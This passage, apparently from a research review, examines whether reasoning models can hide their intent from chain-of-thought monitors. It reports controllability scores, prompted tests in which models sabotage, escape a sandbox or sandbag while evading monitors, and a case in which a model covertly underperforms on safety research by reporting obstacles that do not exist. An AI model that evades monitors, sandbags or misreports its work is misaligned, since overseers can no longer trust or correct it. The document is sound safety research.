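A developer whose model scores well on such tests can claim level 2 for the kinds of task and lengths of reasoning tested, with a monitor at least as good as the one in the test. To extend the claim to everything people do with the model, the developer also needs evidence that the tasks are representative. OpenAI itself cautions that the tests may be unrealistic, that models may detect that they are being tested, and that the results may not apply to misbehaviour in real use.

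Recall can also become harder to measure as models improve, because the measurement requires cases of misbehaviour and a better-behaved model produces fewer of them. For Astra, OpenAI left out any outcome-property result based on fewer than three positive cases, which is a low bar. Tests on neutral tasks avoid this problem, but nobody knows how well they predict failures that matter.

Even an excellent score doesn't reach level 3, because it mostly measures recall on cases where the model had no particular reason to hide its intent. Recall could be far lower when the model is hiding it.

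Level 4 is even further away. Astra's clumsy attempt in ShadeArena is evidence about its skill on that task with that prompt, and it might do better with a different task or prompt.

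## What tests that ask a model to hide its reasoning show

A level 3 claim is that reasoning stays readable even when somebody asks the model to hide it or rewards it for doing so. Researchers can test this only by asking a model to hide its reasoning. In the gentler tests, they give the model a harmless rule about its chain of thought, such as a word to avoid, and see whether it can comply. In the harsher ones, they tell the model to do something forbidden without letting a monitor notice. In March 2026, tests with harmless rules suggested that models had very little control over their reasoning. By September, this was no longer true of OpenAI's newest model.

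### Rules about the chain of thought

Suppose someone tells the leap-year agent to fix the function without writing the word "February" in its reasoning. A program can check whether the agent complied by searching the reasoning for that word. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a collection of 14,076 such tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a hard science question or a software bug, with one instruction about the chain of thought. In one example, the model has to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome".

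The instructions ask the model to leave something out of its reasoning, add something to it or change its style. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) is a follow-up that combines tasks from CoT-Control with some from an older collection. Its instructions include avoiding first-person expressions, numbering every sentence and reasoning in Spanish. A model's CoT controllability score is the share of its chains of thought that obey the instruction. A low score is good news for monitoring, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning on request may also be unable to keep a plan out of it.

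Chen and colleagues tested 13 reasoning models. Four of the researchers wrote a post for OpenAI's website, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which gives a range from 0.1% to at most 15.4% "for any current frontier model we tested".

The models had trouble following the instruction specifically in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 61.9% of the time when the instruction applied to its final answer and 2.7% of the time when it applied to its chain of thought. The models don't seem to have misunderstood the instruction, since they often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and kept breaking it.

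Several things affected the score:

- **Length and difficulty.** Models had less control when they reasoned for longer, when the problem was harder, and when they needed the chain of thought to get the right answer.
- **Training.** Over the course of reinforcement learning, the score of one small open model, a version of OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten. Scores also fell after reasoning training in four model families.
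- **Size.** In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off.
- **Knowing about the monitor.** Telling models that somebody was monitoring or evaluating them raised the score by up to 4 percentage points.

OpenAI calls the last effect slight but noticeable, though 4 points would more than double the score of a model that starts at 2% or 3%. Chen and colleagues also used a program to search for prompts that would increase this control. It found some that worked on the instructions used in the search, but they helped little with new kinds of instruction.

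The researchers concluded that controllability was unlikely to undermine monitoring for now, but they admitted that they didn't know why it was so low or whether it would stay low. OpenAI therefore proposed using the score as an early warning and committed to reporting it in the system cards of future frontier models.

### Scores for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) was the first card to include this test. OpenAI reports scores for chains of thought of a given length, because shorter ones are easier to control and a model that wrote less would otherwise score higher. However, OpenAI changed the unit of length from characters to tokens between cards.

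| Model | CoT controllability | Length of the chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |

The top two rows are comparable with each other, and so are the bottom three, but comparing across the two groups is risky. English text averages about four characters per token, so 10,000 characters is roughly 2,500 tokens, at least twice the length used for the later models. This difference alone might explain the increase from 0.3% to 1.7%. The 60.9% figure is also not comparable with the 15.4% from March, which covers chains of thought of every length.

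The rise from 1.7% to 60.9% is too large to dismiss, and OpenAI found an increase on all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction. The figures exclude the tool-use and software tasks, though OpenAI says results on the questions closely track those on the full collection. Comparing chains of thought of the same length may understate the change. Astra tends to write less than Sol, so its 1,000-token chains of thought probably come from harder problems, on which models usually have less control.

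The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own controllability test and found that Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. These figures are comparable only with each other, because scores depend heavily on the instructions and the length of the reasoning. Sol scored 16.1% on OpenAI's test, for example. AISI also found that Astra's control, like that of earlier models, weakened considerably over longer stretches.

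### Hiding a task from a monitor

A prompted evasion test measures the danger more directly. Researchers give the model an ordinary task and a secret side task, and tell it to hide the side task from the monitor. They then count how often it completes the side task without the monitor flagging it.

In July 2025, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. The condition at the start of that title matters a great deal for Astra, which OpenAI put through several evasion tests in 2026. In each, OpenAI removed the secret instruction from the transcript before the monitor read it. The results depend heavily on what else the monitor could see.

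| What OpenAI told Astra to do covertly | Monitor that saw only the chain of thought | Monitor that saw the actions as well |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage simulated OpenAI services during a coding task | Astra evaded it far better than Sol did | Evasion close to zero with a specialised monitor |
| Escape from a restricted environment during a coding task | Astra evaded it, especially at lower reasoning effort | No successful evasion |
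| Attack a decoy storage system | Recall well below the 100% seen without any mention of a monitor | Recall of 100% |
| Fail multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities | Recall below 11% (nearly 100% for Sol) | Recall close to zero (also for Sol) |
| Fail coding tasks | Recall of zero | Recall of 2.1% |

Astra can therefore conceal its intent, at least on these tasks and from a monitor that reads only its reasoning. One clear success is enough to refute a level 4 claim about a model, and Astra succeeded in several settings. Level 3 also fails for these tasks.

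For sabotage and escape, a monitor that also sees the actions still works well, because disabling a safeguard takes an action, and that action stays in the record however innocent the reasoning looks. But OpenAI gives an example in which Astra got past a specialised monitor that could see everything. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice, which ranks the issues it detects and pages the security team only for the most urgent. OpenAI counted a run as a successful evasion if it avoided that top ranking, so some of these runs may still have received a less urgent flag.

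Access to a model's actions helps a monitor much less against sandbagging. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same whether the model made a mistake or failed on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on the questions about dangerous capabilities, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor built to look for sandbagging in the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures even when Sol was trying to hide them, but missed most of Astra's. The monitor that also had access to the actions was a general one from OpenAI's working system, so the two columns aren't directly comparable in these rows. That general monitor caught fewer than half of Astra's deliberate failures on coding tasks, even when Astra hadn't been told to hide them. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

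The decoy test also gives some evidence about models' propensity to conceal. OpenAI had to order Astra to attack the decoy, because it seldom did so unprompted. In some runs, OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but didn't ask it to evade the monitor. Recall still fell substantially, and it fell further when OpenAI did ask for evasion. Sol showed no such tendency. Astra's response is more worrying than obedience to an instruction to hide, but it is ambiguous, because Astra was already carrying out an attack on orders. The message also described exactly what the monitor could and couldn't see, which a model might reasonably take as a hint. In the sandbagging test with multiple-choice questions, a similar notice made little difference to recall.

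Astra did fail to hide its work when OpenAI asked it to solve a maths problem in secret while writing software. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them alongside the main task, but a monitor that saw everything and knew to look for irrelevant maths caught it every time. Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task. The condition in the 2025 title therefore still seems to hold, since Astra was caught when the secret task itself needed long written reasoning. This result is the basis for OpenAI's suggestion that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection about harmful tasks whose written reasoning looks innocent, because in this test any maths at all revealed the secret task.

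OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to its system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring "in some tests". The quoted passage doesn't give the size of the change, so it can't be used to extend the series of controllability scores. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes any reassuring result from a staged test harder to trust.

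### Is obeying a rule the same as hiding intent?

OpenAI illustrates Astra's new control over its reasoning with a physics problem about decaying particles, which Astra was told to work through in alternating capital and small letters. Astra did this perfectly, but it also set out its calculation step by step, and a monitor could follow every line. CoT-Control counts this as a success even though Astra hid none of its reasoning.

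A high score may therefore exaggerate the danger. It might also come from a stronger tendency to follow instructions rather than greater ability, since the score depends on both. A low score could understate the danger if hiding a plan is easier than following odd spelling rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the test might over- or underestimate controllability, and says that an ideal test would use models that pursue bad goals without being told to.

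When Chen and colleagues discussed the work online, a commenter suggested that a test with covert side tasks, such as SHADE-Arena, would be closer to the real threat, and noted that Claude models were improving rapidly there, from 0.8% for Sonnet 4.5 to 17.6% for Opus 4.6. One of the researchers agreed that such a test would be useful but defended the simpler CoT-Control. The researcher said that current models seem to have little tendency to pursue harmful side tasks. Even when researchers give them a reason to, they may fail because they are unreliable or because they honestly report what they are doing, so failure reveals little about their ability. CoT-Control avoids this problem because its rules are harmless. The rules are also very simple, and the researcher argued that a model unable to avoid a single word is unlikely to manage the more complex control a covert side task requires.

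This reply is persuasive if control over reasoning is a single skill and concealment is harder than following spelling rules. But the two may be different skills, because writing in capitals requires getting every word right, while keeping quiet about a side task may only require leaving out one subject. The researcher conceded part of this point, saying that the test would miss purely computational side tasks, such as arithmetic, that a model can do without writing anything down.

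Another commenter was more worried about a model that steers its reasoning towards plausible excuses for what it wants to do. The researcher expected this to be harder than avoiding a word because it would take more effort, but added that somebody would have to check. The Astra results offer a rough check on the proxy as a whole. Astra scored far higher than Sol on CoT-Control and was also much better at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. This matches the direction of the early warning, although two models from one company can't establish a general rule.

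### Could a model fail the test on purpose?

A low score on CoT-Control could lead developers to trust a model's chain of thought, which could give the model an incentive to score badly deliberately. One commenter noticed that newer, more capable Claude models did worse than older ones, and asked whether sandbagging might be partly responsible.

The researcher thought not, citing the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, in which Anthropic reported that the model could sandbag more effectively than its predecessors only if it had hidden, unmonitored reasoning. The researcher offered two other explanations as hypotheses. Newer models had undergone more reinforcement learning, which lowers controllability, and Anthropic might have trained some of the older ones in a way that put pressure on their chains of thought.

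The system card is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic's tests concerned sandbagging on research tasks, where a model has to do worse than it could without its reasoning revealing this. To fail CoT-Control, a model only has to reason as it normally would and ignore the rule, which nearly every model did anyway. The models' remarks about breaking the rule suggest that they tried to follow it and failed, but citing those remarks as evidence already assumes that the chain of thought is honest. Still, nobody has produced evidence that any model deliberately underperformed on CoT-Control, and the fall in OLMo's score during training has a simpler explanation than strategy.

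OpenAI has since shown that a model can manipulate a related kind of test. OpenAI gave Astra coding tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, and the monitor caught less of the cheating when OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable than when it told Astra to be more monitorable. The instructions made little difference for Sol. But a model that wanted to mislead its developers would want to look more monitorable, and Astra seemed unable to raise its score when OpenAI asked it to.

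Astra's 60.9% is solid evidence that it can follow such rules, whatever its motives, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. The 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking is good evidence about what the model did when OpenAI asked, but weaker evidence about what it could have done, because a model can pretend to lack an ability.

### When training increases control

A prompt may also fail to bring out an ability that a little training would reveal. The automatic search for better prompts had largely failed on new instructions, which could have meant the ability wasn't there. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (November 2026) tried training instead. They started with 15,000 maths problems that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had solved correctly. Another model rewrote the reasoning for each problem in the voice of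 a character, such as Sherlock Holmes or a deadpan rail scheduler, and the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on the rewritten reasoning. None of the examples involved hiding anything.

The trained model became better at following CoT-Control instructions it had not been trained on, such as avoiding a given word. Yong and colleagues then gave the original and trained models a main task and a side task. A monitor read the models' reasoning, and the researchers scored the monitor with g-mean², counting only side tasks the model had completed.

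| Model and instruction | Average g-mean² |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.94 |
| Trained model, no instruction to hide | 0.68 |
| Trained model, told to hide the side task | 0.22 |

The original model's monitorability changed relatively little when the researchers told it to hide the side task. A model with little control over its reasoning should behave this way, so the result supports the idea behind CoT-Control. But developers can take less comfort from a modest score, because the trained model obeyed only about 23% of the CoT-Control instructions, and that was enough control for it to hide a good deal from the monitor.

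The drop from 0.94 to 0.68 is the more surprising result, because nobody had asked the model to hide anything. Yong and colleagues describe it as a propensity to omit evidence, which a model can do without trying to hide anything. Training on reasoning in a character's voice may have broken the model's habit of announcing each job before doing it. The trained model also wrote shorter chains of thought, but this doesn't fully explain the drop, which persisted between chains of similar length.

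It is also unclear whether the extra control caused the omissions. The same training produced both, and Yong and colleagues say they haven't identified the mechanism. The training made the model worse at maths, although it completed side tasks about as often as before. The researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so they can't say whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect on monitorability. They cite an OpenAI study from the same month that found controllability rose during reinforcement learning in Astra-class models, the opposite of what happened to OLMo.

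As with Astra, the need for written reasoning limited what the model could hide. Yong and colleagues sorted physics problems by whether the trained model could answer them without a chain of thought in any of 20 attempts. When it had no instruction to hide, its g-mean² was 0.16 below the original model's on problems it could sometimes answer without one, but only 0.07 below on problems it couldn't. Telling it to hide the problems that needed reasoning made a difference mainly when its chains of thought were short. They also trained a much larger model, Kimi-K2.6, the same way and tested it as an agent. It too revealed less about side tasks that took only a few steps, but monitoring was almost perfect in longer runs without an instruction to hide.

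The trained model could also use its new control to reveal more. When Yong and colleagues asked it to state any hidden task or outside influence in its reasoning, its monitorability generally improved and, on one set of tasks, exceeded the original model's. Astra hadn't responded to a similar request in OpenAI's coding test, so the approach may not work for every model. Yong and colleagues don't offer it as a defence against a model working against its overseers, since such a model could ignore the request.

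## Indirect reasons to think a model cannot hide its reasoning

A failed attempt at hiding in a test is only weak evidence that a model cannot hide its intent. People who believe it cannot can also argue that the task is too hard to do without writing, that training never gave the model a reason to hide anything, or that somebody would have noticed its first clumsy attempts. These arguments have some force, but the models OpenAI released in 2026 weakened each of them.

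### Tasks too hard to do without writing

The position paper's necessity argument is that long chains of steps have to pass through the written text. If a harmful plan takes more steps than a model can manage internally, the model has to write some of it down, whatever its motives. This is therefore the only one of these arguments that could hold even for a model trying its hardest to hide its reasoning.

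To apply it, we need to know how much a model can do between one written word and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of this. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate text, counting only steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of 3, because a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Language models do a lot of work in parallel like this, which adds little depth.

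Counting a model's layers would be simpler, but it isn't clear what should count as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead imagine rebuilding the network out of very simple operations, such as adding two numbers, multiplying them, or applying a basic function to one number. The network's depth is the longest path from input to output in the shallowest possible rebuild. (They limit the size of the rebuild, because otherwise a gigantic lookup table of answers would make any computation look shallow.)

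Their worked example is a tiny network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four units each, and puts out one number:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a basic function, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 4.
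- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Suppose the network runs three times, with each output becoming the next input. If people can read the outputs in between, the opaque serial depth is still 9, because no unreadable stretch is longer than that. If they can't, it may be as high as 27. A readable chain of thought breaks up a language model's computation in the same way.

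Finding the shallowest rebuild of a real model is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the bound ranges from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the text's length adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound, so a longer prompt gives a model little extra room for hidden reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite work in complexity theory suggesting that low-depth computations can't solve certain planning problems if some widely believed conjectures are true. A network of limited depth should therefore have difficulty doing much planning between words, and serious sabotage would probably require planning.

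These numbers are hard to turn into a claim about any particular danger, because a bound on what the model can do internally helps only if someone also has an estimate of what the task requires. A bound of 11,662 additions and multiplications can't be converted into a number of thoughts, and nobody knows how much depth a given act of sabotage requires, though the leap-year shortcut surely requires very little.

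The calculation also depends on which text counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say there is no precise definition of this. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the text, preferably with stress tests that look for questions they can't answer, or considering what training rewarded the text for. If a model's words carried private meanings, its chain of thought would no longer count as readable, and the opaque serial depth would be far greater. A developer therefore can't use opaque serial depth to avoid testing for concealment, because the calculation already assumes that the chain of thought is readable.

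### How much Astra can do without writing

AISI measured how hard a competition maths problem Astra could solve without a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, up more than eightfold from 3.6 minutes for Sol. This means Astra solved about half of the problems that would take a person half an hour.

AISI had little time for its tests and warns that the estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. It didn't test whether Astra evades monitors in practice, and makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability. A time horizon for maths problems may not apply to sabotage. But even if the true increase were half as large, Astra could still do considerably more than Sol without leaving a record.

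This fits the results of OpenAI's evasion tests, in which the monitor always caught Astra when the secret task needed long written reasoning. The necessity argument therefore still works for sufficiently hard tasks, but how hard they must be differed between Astra and Sol.

People also need access to the written reasoning. AISI found that the summaries of Astra's reasoning available to outside users were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks. Someone who relies on those summaries could miss reasoning that the model had to write down.

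The threshold will probably keep rising. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how different stages of a model's development affect two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to a summary by Inc. Russia, a business magazine. OpenAI found that no-CoT reasoning improves with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower *perplexity* in the base model, the model before any reasoning training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text.

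Developers can hardly avoid this second cause, since the first stage of training teaches a model to predict text. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with better base models can do more without written reasoning. draganover asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship between their models' perplexity and their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. With those figures, outsiders could estimate how much a new, untested model could do without writing out its reasoning.

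OpenAI concludes that as models become more intelligent, their chains of thought will become harder to monitor. But it calls its two measures imperfect proxies, and Inc. Russia reports that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI's study is therefore better evidence about whether monitoring will get harder than about how many cases a monitor will miss.

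### Extra computation that leaves no text

A *looped* model, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends its internal results through the same layers several times before it writes each token. A 48-layer model that loops four times runs as many layers per token as a 192-layer model, without storing more parameters. If the largest Gemma 3 model looped its whole stack four times, its upper bound would rise from 11,662 to roughly 47,000.

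A looped model still has to write a token at the end of each set of loops, which limits how much it can do silently. Other designs would weaken the necessity argument more. If a model could pass unreadable results directly from one token to the next, its opaque serial depth would grow with the length of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that depth would have no limit if the model had a permanent memory that nobody could read.

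People disagree about whether looping explains Astra's lower monitorability. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped model, but Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, describe this as speculation. OpenAI has denied that the architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports both this denial and a critic's doubts. Korbak, who worked at OpenAI at the time, attributed the drop to greater intelligence, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that several people in the dispute had co-written the 2025 position paper. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

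Both explanations could be partly right. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes that it has to work through in writing, and looping could further reduce its need to write. OpenAI's November finding that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought makes the looping explanation more plausible, but it doesn't establish what happened in Astra.

Wang and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of monitorability in looped models. They mainly used Ouro, a family of small open models from ByteDance in which researchers can change the number of loops without retraining. They gave the models questions with an extra piece of information, such as the user's guess at the answer, and told them not to reveal that they had relied on it. A monitor then checked whether the reasoning gave this away. These are the scores for the smaller Ouro model on the three sets of questions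 where extra loops made a clear difference:

| Questions | 4 loops (the default) | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

A higher score means the monitor caught more of the cases where the extra information made the difference. The model answered most types of question about as well with more loops, and neither its success rate nor the length of its reasoning fully explains the decline. The scores stayed fairly stable on the other five sets of questions.

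Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is less controlled, because the models also differed in their training. The Ouro results are limited too, because they come from a single family of small models and the logic set had only 50 questions. Extra loops can evidently make it easier for a model to leave things out on some tasks, but a developer couldn't tell how monitorable a model is just from knowing that it loops. The tests can't settle the dispute about Astra, a far more capable model.

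### Reasoning that nobody graded

Another argument is based on how developers train their models. If the training score never depends on the chain of thought, training does not reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent, so there is no reason to expect it to learn how.

The best-known evidence comes from a March 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues trained a coding agent that had opportunities to cheat, and lowered its score when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Light pressure of this kind could improve the agent's behaviour, but under heavier pressure the agent learned to keep cheating without revealing this in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to apply strong pressure directly to the chain of thought, even though this means giving up some improvement in behaviour.

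The experiment is good evidence that grading can teach a model to hide its intent. It doesn't show that a model whose reasoning nobody graded can't hide its intent, though many people have taken it that way. Such a model might acquire the ability in some other way, much as someone who never took acting lessons may still be able to keep a straight face. The absence of pressure is also better evidence about whether a model tends to hide its intent than about whether it can.

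Researchers have since found several other ways for a model to gain control over its reasoning or become harder to monitor. One is training in characters' voices, which Yong and colleagues tried. OpenAI reported in November that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase controllability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) worked with one model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because it had learned to write shorter chains of thought, and another whose reasoning was harder to monitor because of extra training on synthetic documents.

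Astra became much better at hiding its reasoning when told to, and OpenAI says direct pressure didn't cause the drop in its monitorability. If that is right, Astra is a counterexample to the idea that a model learns to hide its reasoning only if it is penalised for incriminating thoughts.

Bakker and Anwar also improved monitorability in all of the damaged models by adding a stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. This stage used no monitor or labelled examples of misbehaviour. It could help developers keep reasoning readable in ordinary use, but it wouldn't show that a model had lost the ability to hide its intent. Researchers would still have to test for that ability.

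### When developers graded reasoning by accident

The argument also depends on its premise being true, and in 2026 two developers disclosed that it was false for some of their models. OpenAI found that some of its language-model graders had been able to see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI discovered the mistake only after building a system to detect such grading and running it on past training. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

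OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Its main evidence was that letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on its score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

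Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, saw an early draft of OpenAI's report and mostly agreed with it. Redwood's reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added. The remaining concern is that grading might have had an effect too rare for these measurements to detect.

Redwood illustrates this with a hypothetical case. OpenAI used the affected grader on 1.5% of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that in 0.1% of those runs, the model mentioned a wish for power and the grader marked it down. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while its reasoning stayed just as informative about everything else, so its monitorability score wouldn't change. This would involve about 15 in every million runs. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Redwood argues that large developers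 train their models so extensively that even a tiny fraction of that training might exceed the amount in almost any published experiment. The corrected figure makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and outsiders can't check because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret.

OpenAI's best reply is a set of experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. Nearly all of them used more graded samples than any of the released models had, and they didn't substantially change the features of the reasoning that OpenAI measured. Redwood finds this compelling for those features, but points out that others, such as whether a model occasionally mentions a troubling goal, might change at a different speed.

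Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the grading suppressed evidence of this sort. Even if it did, Redwood thinks the models' reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt at a harmful action. But researchers would have missed a sign of bad aims, and later models trained on these models' outputs might inherit the problem. Redwood also says that such inheritance, or training the final answers to look good, may well have reduced monitorability more than the accidental grading did.

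Readers who trust OpenAI can treat the incident as fairly minor. But Redwood says the report would be "absolutely not convincing" to anyone who assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people, and some of the most important information appeared only after Redwood asked for it. The incident is therefore a bigger problem for safety arguments than for these models. A developer that says it never graded the reasoning is making a claim about its own records, and both developers had to correct theirs after training their models.

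### Clumsy attempts before competent ones

People usually do new things badly at first. If the same is true of models, their first attempts at hiding intent should be easy to spot. A developer that watches each new model closely and sees no clumsy attempts could then conclude that models are not yet close to hiding intent well.

OpenAI's controllability scores followed something like this progression, rising steeply from GPT-5.5 in April 2026 to Astra in September. On the physics problem that Astra worked through in alternating capitals, GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether and how to obey the rule, then broke it. Sol seemed to look for a way around the rule and never followed it. Anyone following these tests could have seen the ability developing, so the early warning OpenAI had proposed in March did work.

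But the warning period was short. The monitor that caught nearly all of Sol's covert sandbagging on multiple-choice questions missed most of Astra's, so anyone who had concluded from Sol's failures that models were bad at covert sandbagging would have been right for only one generation. Clumsiness in today's model is therefore only weak evidence that the next one will be clumsy.

These attempts were also visible because OpenAI asked for them. In ordinary use, a developer would see clumsy attempts only if a model tried to hide its reasoning while it was still bad at it. A model with no intent to hide anything won't try, and its ability may grow unnoticed as a side effect of other training. A model that intended to hide something, and could judge its own chances, might wait until it was likely to succeed. In either case, the developer would see no failed attempts before the model became competent.

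A model that can hide its reasoning may still sometimes fail to do so. When OpenAI told Astra to escape secretly from a restricted environment, the model was more likely to mention the plan in its reasoning if it reasoned for longer. A developer who saw only the runs in which Astra mentioned the plan might have concluded that it couldn't hide it, when it was already doing so in other runs.

A later finding shows how an unprompted problem might first appear. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes how OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra, when working on AI safety research, added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave Astra matched coding tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were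 described as work on AI capabilities. Sol hadn't behaved this way.

In most of the original sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. Some traces did appear, such as a brief ethical doubt about the task. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing them openly.

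If Williams is right, Astra may not have been trying to hide anything. Even so, a developer who accepted the early-failures argument would have expected models to state decisions to underperform openly before making them silently, and Sol had given no such warning. Williams also suggests that misalignment may become harder to detect as developers remove its more visible forms. OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem because Astra's work was poor, and a model that underperformed more skilfully might not have given them that clue.

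## How one finding changed from research paper to headline

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely obeyed harmless rules about their chains of thought, such as a ban on one word. Some accounts of the study turned this into a claim that models cannot hide what they think. In September, when OpenAI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra, some reporters made the opposite mistake. They described a model that hides its reasoning, although OpenAI had told it to evade its monitors.

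The news reports and blog posts below come from web searches for coverage of the March study, the 2025 position paper, Astra, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers. They were chosen because their wording differs, so they can't show how common either mistake is.

### From "struggle to control" to "can't hide"

OpenAI presented the study in a website post by Korbak and three colleagues, and added "and that's good" to the paper's title. It used the same test in the GPT-5.4 system card. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* also reported the finding as good news. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, was a warning instead. Gend's *CoT-Control*, a blog post from a company that helps businesses adopt AI, is useful here only as an example of wording. Its headline includes the words "Why AI Reasoning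 Models Can't Hide Their Thinking".

| Source | Strongest wording | Qualification | Level of the strongest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Models "struggle to control their chains of thought" | They don't know why control is low or whether it will stay low | 3, for harmless rules only |
| OpenAI's post | Models "might similarly lack the ability to obfuscate their reasoning" | Low controllability is "not sufficient on its own to guarantee high monitorability" | 4, as a conjecture |
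| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card | The same words, about a test meant "to bound this risk" | The test is an "early warning sign" | 4, as a conjecture |
| The Decoder | The model "can't disguise its thinking process to dodge monitoring systems" | A low score only suggests this, and the test is a proxy | 4, attributed to the researchers |
| Shivam | Today's models "generally lack the ability to reliably manipulate or disguise their reasoning" | More capable models may gain the ability | 4, softened by "generally" and "reliably" |
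| Gend | Models "Can't Hide Their Thinking" | "at least for now" | 4, outright |

The move to level 4, the claim that a model is unable to hide its intent, began with OpenAI. The study had shown that models usually failed to follow harmless rules. OpenAI wrote in its post that this suggests they might also lack the ability to disguise their reasoning from a monitor. The conjecture is reasonable, and OpenAI hedged it with "suggests" and "might". The Decoder kept "suggests" but changed "might lack the ability" to "can't". Gend's headline has neither hedge. The aggregator AInauten's summary of OpenAI's post praises "transparency through incapacity", although it also mistakes the test for a technique for steering models.

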